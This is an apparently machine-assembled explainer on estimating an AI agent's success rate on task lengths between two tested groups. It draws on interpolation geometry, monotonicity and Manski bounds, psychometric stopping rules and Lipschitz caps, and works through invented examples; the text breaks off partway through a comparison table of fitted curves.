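# Inferring what an AI system can do in an untested middle range from results at both ends

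## What is an inference from both ends, and how does it differ from interpolation and extrapolation?

A bracketing inference is a conclusion about untested intermediate cases, drawn from results on two separate groups of tested cases, one on each side. For example, a surveyor who strikes granite on both banks of a river supposes that there is granite under the water too. Someone whose milk was fresh on Monday and sour on Friday knows that it turned in between, but not whether it was still drinkable on Wednesday. People reason the same way wherever tests are expensive and concentrated on convenient cases, as in the evaluation of artificial intelligence. An evaluator may have many results on very short tasks, a few on very long ones, and almost none on the lengths that a customer or regulator wants to know about.

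In statistics, interpolation estimates values between known points, and extrapolation estimates values beyond them. People tend to trust interpolation and be wary of extrapolation. An inference from both ends sounds like interpolation because it draws a conclusion about the middle, so it tends to be trusted too. That trust is usually justified when the gap is narrow and only one thing varies. But the gap can be wide, and intermediate cases can differ from the tested ones in ways unrelated to being in the middle.

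### The parts of the inference

In an invented example, an evaluator tests an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step work on a computer) on 40 short tasks and 20 long ones, measuring each task's length by the time a skilled human needs for it. The short tasks are centred on 4 minutes, and the agent passes 36 of them. The long tasks are centred on 11.3 hours (679 minutes), and the agent passes 4. The evaluator tested no tasks of lengths in between. A client asks how the agent would do on tasks that take a skilled human 2 hours.

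To answer, the evaluator needs an axis, which orders the cases so that "between" has a meaning. Here the axis is human working time. The end groups are the two bounded sets of tested cases. If the short group runs from 2 to 8 minutes and the long group from 8 to 16 hours, the gap runs from 8 minutes to 8 hours. The top of the gap is 60 times its bottom, or nearly six doublings, while the short group covers two doublings and the long group one. The evaluator also needs a bridging assumption, which is an assumption about the gap that lets them use the end results to draw a conclusion about 2-hour tasks.

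The conclusion about the middle depends mostly on the bridging assumption, which people often leave unstated. The 60 results cover only the 60 tasks tested, so they are logically consistent both with an agent that passes every 2-hour task and with one that fails them all. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every result and disagree about the middle without either having made a mistake.

### Matching ends, opposed ends, and how much to claim

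In the invented case, the ends are opposed because the agent succeeds on 90 percent of the short tasks and 20 percent of the long ones. Chance is a poor explanation of the difference, since the 95 percent confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) are far apart, at 77 to 96 percent for the short tasks and 8 to 42 percent for the long ones. If the agent had passed 18 of the 20 long tasks, the ends would match at 90 percent each.

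If the results at the two ends are opposite, something must change between them, but the results don't show where or how. Matching results don't show any change, so an evaluator may assume the middle is like the ends and miss a dip between them. In the example of the surveyor's river, granite on both banks doesn't rule out a band of broken rock between them, and the river may run there because the rock was weak. Similarly, the middle range may have gone untested for a reason that is related to how the system would perform there.

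With opposed ends, the weakest claim is that the success rate changes somewhere between the two groups. The only bridging assumption this needs is that the tested tasks are typical of their lengths, but it tells the client little, since the change might come at 15 minutes or at 7 hours. A stronger claim puts bounds on the 2-hour success rate. For example, if success never rises as tasks get longer (an assumption known as monotonicity), the rate lies between 20 and 90 percent, ignoring sampling error. The strongest claim gives a particular value, such as 45 percent, which requires the evaluator to assume a specific curve joining the ends.

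Economists face this trade-off too, and they use the term partial identification for reporting the whole range of answers that the data and some modest assumptions allow. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats a single value as something that may result from strengthening the assumptions, not as the goal. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) repeats what the economist Charles Manski named the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which states that a result becomes less believable the more a researcher assumes. When the range is large, the paper advises researchers to accept that they cannot conclude as much as they would like. Clients will be unhappy with an answer like "between 20 and 90 percent," so researchers are understandably under pressure to supply a curve.

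### Interpolation by position

The philosopher Toby Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, gives definitions precise enough to settle what a bracketing inference is in geometrical terms. He considers an unknown function, which here would be the success rate as a function of a task's features, and a set of points x₁, x₂, … at which someone has observed its value. A new point x is a weighted combination of the old ones when

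x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … , with the weights α adding up to 1.

If every weight is between 0 and 1, x is a mixture of the tested points, and the set of all such mixtures is their convex hull. On a line, the convex hull is the segment from the lowest tested point to the highest, and on a plane, it is the polygon a rubber band would make around the points. If weights may also be negative or larger than 1, the combinations can lie beyond the tested points, and together they form the affine hull. This is the smallest endless flat space, such as a line or a plane, that contains all the tested points.

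Ord defines interpolation as estimating the function at a new point inside the convex hull of the data, and extrapolation as estimating it outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull. He coins the word "hyperpolation" for estimating it anywhere else. If all the data lie along one line drawn across a sheet of paper, estimating between the points is interpolation, estimating further along the line is extrapolation, and estimating anywhere else on the sheet is hyperpolation.

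If the 2-hour task is described only by its length, a conclusion about it is clearly an interpolation. The centres of the two end groups are 4 minutes and 679 minutes, and 120 minutes is a weighted average of them, with weights of about 0.83 and 0.17. Both weights are positive, so 120 minutes lies between the two centres. This would still be true if the evaluator measured length in hours or in doublings, because neither change of scale alters the order of points on a single axis.

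Knowing where a task lies relative to the tested ones does not determine the system's success rate on it. Ord states explicitly that none of the three problems is well-posed, in the mathematician's sense of having one right answer, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points. People narrow down the answers by requiring smoothness, preferring simple functions, or giving a probability distribution over answers instead of a single one. These are bridging assumptions, and people make them for interpolation as much as for extrapolation.

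### When the gap is wide

The wider the gap, the more the estimate depends on the assumption. The simplest way to estimate the result for 2-hour tasks is to draw a straight line between the two end results. If the line is straight in minutes, a 2-hour task sits 17 percent of the way along it, and the estimate is 78 percent. If the line is straight in doublings of task length, the same task sits two-thirds of the way along, and the estimate is 44 percent. Both lines are interpolations that pass exactly through both results, so the 34-point difference comes entirely from the choice of scale.

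The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, call this model dependence, meaning the difference between the predictions of two models that fit the data about equally well. They prove a ceiling on it. Let g₁ and g₂ be two such models, let x* be a place in the data where the two agree, and let x be the place in question. Suppose that neither model can change faster than some fixed rate per unit of distance, L₁ for one and L₂ for the other. On the way from x* to x the first model can move by at most L₁ times the distance and the second by at most L₂ times the distance. At worst they move in opposite directions, and so

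|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · |x − x*|.

This ceiling depends only on distance from the data, not on whether x lies between tested points or beyond them. In the invented case the models agree at both ends, so the nearer end sets the limit. A 2-hour task is 4.9 doublings from the centre of the short group and 2.5 doublings from the centre of the long group. A 64-hour task is also 2.5 doublings from the centre of the long group, in the other direction. The ceiling on model dependence is therefore the same for both tasks, although most people would call the first interpolation and the second extrapolation.

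Interpolation still has some advantages. Inside a gap, a point is never farther from the nearer end than half the gap's width, whereas outside the tested range the distance has no limit. The farther end can also constrain the estimate, if the evaluator is willing to assume a rate of change slow enough for a result that far away to matter. The proof assumes a limit on the rate of change, which helps both kinds of estimate equally by ruling out sudden steps. An agent that copes well until a task outgrows the amount of text it can process at once, and then fails abruptly, would break this assumption wherever the step fell.

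Under a rival definition, which King and Zeng credit to Manski, the 2-hour conclusion counts as extrapolation, not interpolation. On this definition, an inference is an extrapolation when it concerns a point off the support of the data, which means that sampling again in the same way would never yield an observation near that point. An evaluator who draws tasks only from 2 to 8 minutes and from 8 to 16 hours could test thousands more and never try one near 2 hours. King and Zeng prefer to use the convex hull because the support is hard to estimate with more than a few variables. They admit, though, that the hull can mislead when most of the data lie near its boundary and the point of interest sits in "a void in the middle", as it does when there are two end groups with nothing between them.

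*Everything all at once* (2025), which covers the health effects of mixtures such as several pesticides at once, makes the same point about regions inside the hull with little or no data, and adds that estimates there are usually more acceptable than extrapolation. That preference is sensible when tested points closely surround the new one, but it is much less justified across nearly six doublings with no tested points.

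### A second feature

So far the tasks have differed only in length. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, John Burden (2024) treats a type of task as a space with many parameters. A maze has a width, a height, a layout of walls and a goal position, and each particular maze is one point in the space. In such a space, human working time is only one coordinate, so a task can be in the middle of the tested range on that coordinate but far from every tested task on another.

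Suppose some tasks require the agent to read a wiring diagram, and each task has two coordinates, its length in minutes and a 1 or 0 for whether it needs a diagram. None of the 60 tested tasks needed a diagram, so the centres of the two tested groups are at (4, 0) and (679, 0). The client's 2-hour task does need one, so it is at (120, 1). Any weighted combination of the tested points has a second coordinate of 0, even if some weights are negative, so none equals (120, 1). Although the task's length is between the ends, the task is outside both the convex hull and the affine hull of the tested points. This makes the inference a hyperpolation in Ord's terms, a step further from the data than ordinary extrapolation.

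Now let the evaluator add one short task with a diagram, at (4, 1). The three tested points span the whole plane, and the client's task becomes a combination of them:

(120, 1) ≈ −0.17 · (4, 0) + 0.17 · (679, 0) + 1 · (4, 1).

One weight is negative, so this is extrapolation. An evaluator who applied these weights to the success rates would be adjusting the result on the short diagram task by the effect that length had on tasks without diagrams. That is justified only if extra length lowers the success rate by the same amount with a diagram as without, and nobody has tested whether it does. If the evaluator also tests a long diagram task, at (679, 1), the client's task falls inside the hull. The inference is then an interpolation, even though it rests on only two attempts at diagram tasks, because hull membership depends on where the tested points are, not on how many attempts were made at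 each.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), describes an experiment in which the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small neural network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones, even though every odd number lies between two even ones. This can be explained if the numbers enter the network as binary digits. Every even number then ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so although 7 lies between 6 and 8 in size, its last digit has a value that never appeared in that position during training.

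### Many features

Real tasks differ in far more than two respects, and as the number rises, a new task is less likely to fall inside the convex hull of the tested ones. For example, a checklist of eight skills, each of which a task either needs or does not, has 256 possible combinations, which are the corners of an eight-dimensional cube. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the fact that every corner of such a cube lies outside the convex hull of all the others. Even if an evaluator had tested 255 of the combinations, the last one would still be outside their hull. With length added back as a ninth coordinate, a 2-hour task lies inside the hull only if the evaluator has tested the same combination of skills on a task of 2 hours or less and on another of 2 hours or more.

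The problem is nearly as bad when features vary continuously. Balestriero and colleagues restate a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that one more random point falls inside the hull of the first N tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. The threshold grows so quickly because a point inside the hull must have tested points beyond it in every direction, and the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

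The theorem concerns idealised data, so Balestriero and colleagues also counted how many images from standard test sets fall inside the hull of the matching training sets. They first used 50,000 training images of handwritten digits. When they reduced each image to 10 numbers by a random projection, 83 percent of the test images fell inside. With 20 numbers the share was 12 percent, and with 30 it was zero. With a million photographs from the ImageNet collection, the shares for 10, 20 and 30 numbers were 81, 48 and 22 percent. They then repeated the count on the features that a trained network computes, since the network might arrange images in a more orderly way. With 30 of those features, 1 percent of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull.

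Evaluators of AI agents have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that once features outnumber observations, a new point will almost never fall within the hull of the existing ones, and computing the hull becomes useless. Sixty tasks can span at most 59 dimensions. If the evaluator described each task by 60 or more independent features, practically every new task would be a hyperpolation, including another 4-minute task of the kind the agent had just passed 36 times out of 40. According to Burden, the number of test samples must rise exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task space to keep the same coverage.

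### Is the hull a good guide?

Image classifiers make nearly all their predictions on inputs outside the convex hull of their training data, so hull membership cannot separate the good predictions from the bad. Balestriero and colleagues reject it as an indicator of how well a model will generalise, because these classifiers still reach superhuman accuracy.

Laurent Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts their geometry but disputes the conclusions they draw from it. His first illustration uses two artificial neurons, each of which responds most strongly at a different place along a line. Test points that lie between two training points on the line are inside the hull. If every point is instead described by the responses of the two neurons, the line becomes a curve, and the same test points all lie off the straight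 segment that joins the training points, so they are outside the hull. Whether a case counts as interpolation can thus depend on the coordinates chosen to describe it.

He then trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and examined the 128 units in the last layer before the answer. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those units' responses to each image into fewer numbers and then reconstructed them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. With the images described by these few numbers, nearly all the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating in that description. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right: most predictions of such systems lie outside the hull of the raw data but close to interpolation on the lower-dimensional surface where natural data tend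 to gather.

Bonnasse-Gahot's most relevant result for wide gaps comes from his tests with 16 numbers instead of four or eight. About half the test images then fell inside the hull and half outside, so he could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training example better predicted a correct answer. Distance was the better predictor by a clear margin, while hull membership helped reliably in only some of his set-ups. One combination of network and photographs didn't fit this pattern under some measures of distance, but those networks performed poorly in general. The networks tended to be right about images just outside the hull if they were close to a training example, and made more errors on images that were inside the hull but far from any example.

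In these experiments, the known points are training data, and a network predicts the labels of new images. In the evaluator's problem, the known points are test results, and the evaluator makes the prediction. Error rates from digit classifiers therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a forecast for 2-hour tasks will be wrong. But the case for distance also rests on King and Zeng's ceiling, which applies to any two models that satisfy its conditions, including curves an evaluator might draw.

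The hull is still useful as a warning. King and Zeng took 5,814 country-years of political data and asked what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy, a question implicit in many studies of democracy. Only 28.4 percent of these imagined cases fell inside the hull of the real ones. Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside because no autocracy resembled it in other respects, while Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside. When cases are described by only a few well-chosen features, a case outside the hull is generally far from the data, though a case inside may be far from the data too.

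The client's question is easier to answer by distance from the tested tasks than by the hull. The nearest tested tasks take 8 minutes and 8 hours, which are one-fifteenth and four times the length of a 2-hour task. The evaluator has not yet checked whether 2-hour tasks require anything that the tested ones did not.

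## What follows if success can only fall as tasks get harder?

Monotonicity, the assumption that success never rises as tasks get longer, is weaker than any particular curve, because it lets the rate fall at any speed, evenly or all at once, or stay level. To state it formally, write f(x) for the success rate on tasks of length x. Monotonicity means that

f(s) ≥ f(t) whenever s ≤ t.

Let a be a tested length below the gap, b a tested length above it, and x a length in between. Because a is shorter than x, f(a) ≥ f(x). Because x is shorter than b, f(x) ≥ f(b). Together these give

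f(b) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(a).

The invented agent passed 36 of 40 short tasks and 4 of 20 long ones. If success can only fall as tasks get harder, these results give a range of 0.20 to 0.90 for its success rate on 2-hour tasks. Every task in the short group is shorter than 2 hours, so the group's average rate cannot be below the 2-hour rate, and the long group's average likewise cannot be above it. The evaluator does not need to assume that every short task took 4 minutes.

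Monotonicity alone cannot tighten these bounds. An agent's success rate might stay at 90 percent for tasks up to just over 2 hours long and then drop to 20, or drop to 20 after 10 minutes, or drop to 55 in the first hour and to 20 in the fifth. All three patterns satisfy the assumption and fit the results at both ends. Economists call such bounds sharp, meaning every value inside them is compatible with the data and the assumptions.

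The bounds are the same whether the evaluator counts length in minutes or in doublings, since only the order of the tasks matters. Both straight-line estimates, 78 and 44 percent, fall inside them. Neither the width of the gap nor a task's position within it changes the bounds, so a 9-minute task and a 7-hour task get the same bounds as a 2-hour one. Most people would expect the 9-minute task to go much like the 8-minute ones, but justifying that requires a further assumption.

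Sampling error widens the range. The exact 95 percent binomial intervals, which are calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible count, are 0.76 to 0.97 for the short tasks and 0.06 to 0.44 for the long ones. To be safe, the evaluator takes the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second, which puts the 2-hour rate between about 0.06 and 0.97. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time, so the range is wrong at most 5 percent of the time if monotonicity holds. But it excludes less than a tenth of the values from 0 to 1, so the client has learned almost nothing about 2-hour tasks.

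### Why matching ends do better

If the agent instead passes 38 of the 40 short tasks and 18 of the 20 long ones, the bounds on the 2-hour rate are 0.90 and 0.95. Sampling error widens them to 0.68 and 0.99, a range a client could still use.

The difference comes from the width of the bounds, which is f(a) − f(b), the total fall in success rate from one end to the other. If an agent's rate starts at 0.95, ends at 0.90 and never rises in between, the total fall is only 0.05, so it hardly matters where the fall occurs. If the rate goes from 0.90 to 0.20, the fall is 0.70, and monotonicity doesn't determine where it occurs. With opposed ends, the assumption mainly guarantees that the rate crosses 50 percent only once.

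When results at both ends match, the evaluator can therefore draw a strong conclusion about the middle, but it rests almost entirely on the assumption that success can only fall as tasks get harder. The main worry is a dip between the ends, which this assumption excludes by definition. A report of "at least 90 percent" mostly reflects the evaluator's belief that the agent doesn't get worse and then better again.

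### Manski's bounds

Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, derived bounds of this kind for economics, where a researcher sees each person under only one treatment. For example, if extra schooling never lowers anyone's wage, then someone who left school after 12 years and earns $20 an hour would have earned at least $20 after 14 years and at most $20 after 10. For each person, Manski finds all the response curves that fit the observed outcome and never decrease, then aggregates them over the population.

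The same procedure works on the 60 tasks if each is a different job that the evaluator could have set in a shorter or longer version. The agent failed 4 jobs in their short versions, so by monotonicity it would also fail their 2-hour versions. It passed 4 jobs in their long versions, so it would also pass those at 2 hours. It could pass or fail each of the other 52. At 2 hours, the agent would pass between 4 and 56 of the 60 jobs, or 7 to 93 percent.

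This range is wider than 20 to 90 percent because Manski assumes nothing about how people came to receive their treatments. In the evaluator's case, the jobs that became long tasks might be of an easier kind than the jobs that became short ones. The narrower range follows if the two groups of jobs are alike, or under the weaker assumption that the agent would do no better on the long group than on the short group at any given length. Manski and his co-author John Pepper use assumptions of this type, and in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* they describe the general idea as replacing an equality between groups with a weak inequality.

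Further assumptions about shape narrow the range again. In *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, Okumura and Usui (2014) estimated the returns to schooling from a long-running survey of young Americans. They assumed that wages never fall with schooling, that each extra year adds no more than the one before, and that people who chose more schooling would have earned at least as much on average as people who chose less, had both groups had the same amount. Their upper bounds were substantially lower than when they dropped either the second or the third assumption. The narrower range is also less credible, because under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

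### Isotonic regression

An evaluator who wants a fitted curve but is willing to assume only monotonicity can use isotonic regression. Arrange the tested lengths from shortest to longest, with observed success rates y₁, y₂, … and numbers of attempts n₁, n₂, … The method picks the values m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … that minimise

n₁(y₁ − m₁)² + n₂(y₂ − m₂)² + …

Wherever the observed success rate rises from one task length to the next, isotonic regression replaces the two rates with their weighted average, and it repeats this until no rises are left. Suppose the agent passed 17 of the 20 shortest tasks (85 percent) and 19 of the 20 tasks in the longer half of the short group (95 percent). The method assigns both halves their combined rate of 36 out of 40, or 90 percent. The long group stays at 20 percent because it is already lower.

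The formula for isotonic regression has no term for untested lengths, so every curve that falls from 90 to 20 percent within the gap fits equally well. Software usually fills the gap with a step or a straight line by convention, which a reader may mistake for an estimate. At untested lengths, the method supports only the same bounds as before, 20 and 90 percent.

### Tests that score questions nobody asked

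Psychologists have long relied on a stricter form of monotonicity. On a Guttman scale, anyone who passes a hard item also passes every easier one. *Setting Discontinue Rules for Progressive Tests* (Chen, Brinchmann and Braeken, 2025) illustrates this with a scale of six items. A person who scores 3 must have passed the three easiest items and failed the three hardest. Of the 64 possible patterns of passes and failures, only seven obey the rule, one for each score from 0 to 6.

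Suppose the six items form a perfect Guttman scale and a tester gives only the first and last. If the person passes both, they must also pass the four in between, and if they fail both, they must fail those four. If they pass the first and fail the last, five patterns remain possible, and the tester does not know the result of any item in between.

Intelligence tests use this logic to save time. The examiner starts at an item suited to the child's age and, if necessary, works backwards until the child gets several in a row right. This run is called the basal, and the child gets credit for all the easier items without seeing them. The examiner then gives harder items until the child makes a set number of errors, called the ceiling, and counts the remaining items as wrong. On the current Wechsler test for children, Block Design has 13 items and ends after two consecutive errors, while Similarities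 has 23 and ends after three. A McGraw Hill glossary describes the ceiling as "presumed", which is accurate because the child never attempts the remaining items.

These rules work in the opposite direction from a bracketing inference. The examiner tests the range where the child goes from mostly passing to mostly failing, and infers the results on either side. An evaluator whose system does well on short tasks and poorly on long ones has tested both sides but not the range where the change happens. If success can only fall as tasks get harder, those results support conclusions about 1-minute and 30-hour tasks far better than about 2-hour tasks.

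### How often real test-takers break the order

People sometimes get easy items wrong and guess right on hard ones. Myszkowski (2020), in *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, examined 499 students' answers to 12 of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. He counted 2,021 Guttman errors, or about four per student. A Guttman error is a pair of items where a student failed the easier one and passed the harder one. Since 12 items make 66 pairs per student, roughly 6 percent of all pairs were errors.

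The six percent figure is low partly because many pairs left little room for error, since strong students pass both items and weak students fail both. Myszkowski also reports a coefficient that compares the errors with the number expected if passing one item were unrelated to passing another. After he removed 14 students with unusually many errors, the rest still made about 53 percent of that number. The items do have an order, but a single student's results follow it only loosely.

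A ceiling rule can tolerate errors like these if it requires more than one failure before ending the test. When Myszkowski rescored the students as if the test had stopped at their first failure, the new scores correlated at 0.735 with the full scores. When he used two failures in a row instead, the correlation was 0.999. The Wechsler test's publisher accepted a ceiling rule only if it changed fewer than 5 percent of total scores, which suggests that few children in its sample passed items after the point where the rule would have ended the test.

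Other tests do worse. Chen and colleagues studied a picture vocabulary test that 209 Norwegian six-year-olds had taken. The items come in blocks of 12, and the test ends after a block with at least eight errors. Rescoring it to end at seven errors changed the scores of 40 percent of the children, and one child lost 30 points. Some of the lost points were probably lucky guesses, because each item offers four pictures and a child who knows none of the words will get about three in a block right by guessing. But a child with seven errors has five right answers, more than guessing would usually produce, so many of the lost points probably reflected words the children knew.

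Sometimes the items are in the wrong order. Browning, Salvia and Ysseldyke, in *Technical characteristics of the peabody individual achievement test*, found seven mathematics items and one reading item that were significantly easier or harder than their positions implied. Another problem is that real tests count unseen items as failures. According to von Davier, Cho and Pan (2019), in *Effects of Discontinue Rules on Psychometric Properties of Test Scores*, several earlier studies agree that this biases estimates of ability more than the alternatives do.

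### A falling average is not a rule for every task

Monotonicity can be assumed for an average or for each task. Under the average version, the success rate over some mixture of tasks never rises with length. Under the task-level version, an agent that fails a task at one length also fails the same task at every greater length. *Manski Bounds*, a set of course notes, formally defines the assumption for every unit, so people or tasks may respond differently, but none may respond in the direction opposite to the one assumed. For a fixed mixture of tasks, the task-level version implies the average version, but not vice versa.

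The table shows an invented agent that attempts five jobs, each in four lengths.

| Job | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 11 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| C | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| D | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| E | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Success rate | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The bottom row falls by 20 points at each step, but only job C of the five follows the order. Someone who saw only the first and last columns would correctly infer that the average at 2 hours is between 20 and 80 percent. But if they applied the task-level rule to job B, which the agent passes at both ends, they would wrongly conclude that the agent also passes it at 2 hours.

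An evaluator who has checked only averages can therefore make claims only about averages for the same mixture of jobs. At 2 hours, the agent would fail every job for a client whose jobs are all like B and C, and succeed at every job for a client whose jobs are all like A and D. Both results are outside the bounds of 20 to 80 percent, although the bounds are correct for the mixture.

The Raven's results show the same pattern. Students broke the order about four times each. But when Myszkowski compared the success rates of pairs of items across levels of ability, only three pairs significantly switched order, and all three included the first item.

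AI agents with similar average success rates can differ in whether their success falls as tasks get harder. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, looked at 68 agents from a 2019 competition in which each had to reach a reward in a simulated arena. Two had similar overall success rates, but one did well when rewards were large and close, as expected, while the other succeeded and failed with no clear pattern. For a third agent, success declined gradually with distance when the reward was large, but had no clear relation to distance when the reward was small. Assuming that this agent's success can only fall with distance would be reasonable for large rewards but poor for small ones.

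### What a check can find

The usual check is to sort the cases by difficulty, divide them into groups, and look for places where success rises as the cases get harder. Burnell and colleagues score this by correlating the observed sequence of success rates with a sequence that falls at every step, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement. For all the agents together, the score was 1.00 for whether the reward was in front of the agent or behind it, 0.80 for the size of the reward, and 0.60 for its distance.

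Such checks need a lot of data. Myszkowski had nearly 500 students and compared groups of about 100. An evaluator who splits the 40 short tasks in half has only 20 per group. The apparent violation in the isotonic example was a rise from 17 passes to 19. If the two halves were equally hard, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 60 percent of the time, so a real violation of that size would be hard to recognise. Finding no significant violation in small groups is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

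A more serious problem is that none of the 60 results come from tasks between 8 minutes and 8 hours long. Comparing results within the short group can show that 8-minute tasks go better than 2-minute ones, and comparing the two groups can show that long tasks go better than short ones. Neither comparison can show a dip in the untested range. Similarly, no task in the arena competition had a reward 5 to 10 units away, so scores from other distances could not show a problem at that range.

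Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with the vocabulary test. They could evaluate stricter stopping rules than the official one by discarding answers, but they could not fully evaluate the official rule because the children never saw the items after the stopping point. They also warn that an order of difficulty for one group of people may not hold for another, in which case a stopping rule based on it will stop the test too early. Ordering tasks by human working time may have the same problem, because AI agents are very different from the people whose times set the order.

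Good behaviour in the end groups can still support monotonicity in the gap if there is reason to think that tasks throughout the range use the same abilities. Wells, Kofler and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Working Memory in Children with ADHD*, give a reason for caution. They studied a test in which children repeat lists of digits backwards, with lists that get longer until the child fails two of the same length. The researchers gave 34 children every list, even after failures, and counted each digit in its correct place instead of requiring a perfect list. The new scores predicted the children's working memory and school achievement, while the standard scores predicted neither. The researchers had expected the longer lists to matter because short lists may need only simple storage, while longer ones exceed its capacity and require working memory. The sample was small, but the idea also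 applies to agents, since a 2-hour task may need an ability that no 8-minute task does.

The only direct check on the gap is to test tasks inside it, and a few tests are much more informative when the ends match. Suppose the agent fails all three 2-hour tasks the evaluator tries. With opposed ends, monotonicity allows a 2-hour success rate as low as 20 percent. An agent with that rate would fail three in a row about half the time, so the failures are no evidence against monotonicity. With matching ends at 95 and 90 percent, monotonicity requires a 2-hour rate of at least 90 percent, and the chance of three failures would be at most 1 in 1,000. Even if the true rate on long tasks were only 68 percent, the bottom of its confidence interval, the chance would be about 3 percent, and the evaluator would have good reason to suspect a dip.

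## What do smoothness and a fitted curve add?

Monotonicity restricts only the direction in which the success rate can move between the two ends. Smoothness assumptions restrict how fast it can move. The weakest, continuity, only rules out sudden jumps. A cap on the rate of change is stronger, and a fitted curve is stronger still, because it gives a single success rate for each task length.

### Continuity

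A success rate is continuous in task length if it never jumps, so that a small enough change in length makes only a small change in the rate. The intermediate value theorem, a basic result of calculus, then guarantees that the rate passes through every value between the two end results. In the running example, treat each end group as a single point at its centre, so that the agent succeeds on 90 percent of 4-minute tasks and 20 percent of 679-minute tasks. Since

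f(4) = 0.90 > 0.50 > 0.20 = f(679),

there is some length c between 4 and 679 minutes at which f(c) = 0.50.

The theorem doesn't show where c is, because a continuous rate can still fall steeply anywhere in the gap. Without monotonicity, the rate may also cross 50 percent several times. It could fall below 50 percent at 20 minutes, rise back above it at an hour and fall below it again at 5 hours.

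When the rates at both ends are similar, continuity doesn't help the evaluator infer the rates between them. A continuous curve from 95 percent at one end to 90 percent at the other doesn't have to pass through 50 percent, but it can still drop to zero in between.

### A cap on the rate of change

King and Zeng's ceiling on model dependence assumes a limit on how fast two competing models can change. An evaluator can put the same kind of cap, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition, on the success rate itself. Let L be the largest possible change per doubling of task length, and let x be d₁ doublings from the short group at a and d₂ doublings from the long group at b. The rate at x can differ from f(a) by at most L·d₁ and from f(b) by at most L·d₂, so it lies between

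the larger of f(a) − L·d₁ and f(b) − L·d₂, and

the smaller of f(a) + L·d₁ and f(b) + L·d₂.

Suppose the evaluator assumes that the success rate changes by at most 0.15 per doubling of task length. A 2-hour task is 4.91 doublings from the short group and 2.50 from the long group. The 2-hour rate is then at least 0.90 − 0.15 × 4.91 = 0.16. It is at most 0.20 + 0.15 × 2.50 = 0.575, because a higher rate could not fall to 0.20 by the long group. Monotonicity raises the lower bound to 0.20. Together the two assumptions give a range of 0.20 to 0.575, which is much narrower than the 0.20 to 0.90 that monotonicity gives alone.

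The cap also limits where the rate can cross 50 percent. Falling from 90 to 50 percent takes at least 0.40 / 0.15 = 2.67 doublings, and falling from 50 to 20 percent takes at least 2 more, so any crossing must lie between about 25 and 170 minutes.

These conclusions depend on setting L at 0.15. The two end results give a minimum for L of 0.095, because the rate falls by 0.70 over 7.41 doublings. If L is exactly 0.095, the rate must fall in a straight line, and the 2-hour rate is 44 percent. If L is 0.28 or more, the cap doesn't narrow the possible 2-hour rates any further than monotonicity does. The end results cannot give a maximum for L, because they are compatible with any drop in the gap, however steep. An evaluator needs some other reason to believe in a maximum, such as results from similar agents on tasks throughout the range.

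Unlike monotonicity, the cap also depends on the scale. A limit of 0.15 per doubling allows the same fall between 4 and 8 minutes as between 4 and 8 hours. If the evaluator instead assumed a maximum change of 0.002 per minute, the 2-hour rate would have to be at least 0.90 − 0.002 × 116 = 0.67. Both caps fit the end results, but the ranges they give for the 2-hour rate don't overlap.

When the ends match, a cap is a useful alternative to monotonicity because it limits the depth of a dip without assuming that there is none. If the agent had passed 95 percent of short tasks and 90 percent of long ones, then under a cap of 0.15 per doubling the rate could fall as low as 37 percent at about 58 minutes, and no lower than 52.5 percent at 2 hours. A reader who suspects a dip has more reason to accept "at least 52.5 percent" than the "at least 90 percent" that follows from monotonicity.

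### Three curves through the same two points

Most evaluators want a single number, so they fit a curve. Three simple candidates are a straight line in the logarithm of task length, a logistic curve (the S-shape that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits to its results), and a Cauchy sigmoid, which is also S-shaped but flattens out more slowly at the ends. With t for the number of doublings of task length and c for the place where the curve crosses 50 percent, the formulas are:

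- straight line: f = 1/2 − s(t − c)
- logistic: f = 1 / (1 + exp(s(t − c)))
- Cauchy: f = 1/2 − arctan(s(t − c)) / π

Each of the three curves has two adjustable numbers, c and a steepness s, so it can pass exactly through two points. The crossing can be found by transforming the two success rates so that the curve becomes a straight line and 50 percent becomes 0. For the straight line, this only requires subtracting 0.50 from each rate f. For the logistic, the transformation is the log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), and for the Cauchy it is tan(π(f − 1/2)). The crossing's share of the way from the short group to the long one is then the short group's transformed rate divided by the difference between the two transformed rates.

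| Curve | 90% becomes | 20% becomes | Share of the way | Doublings above 4 minutes | Crossing | Rate at 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.571 | 4.23 | 75 min | 44% |
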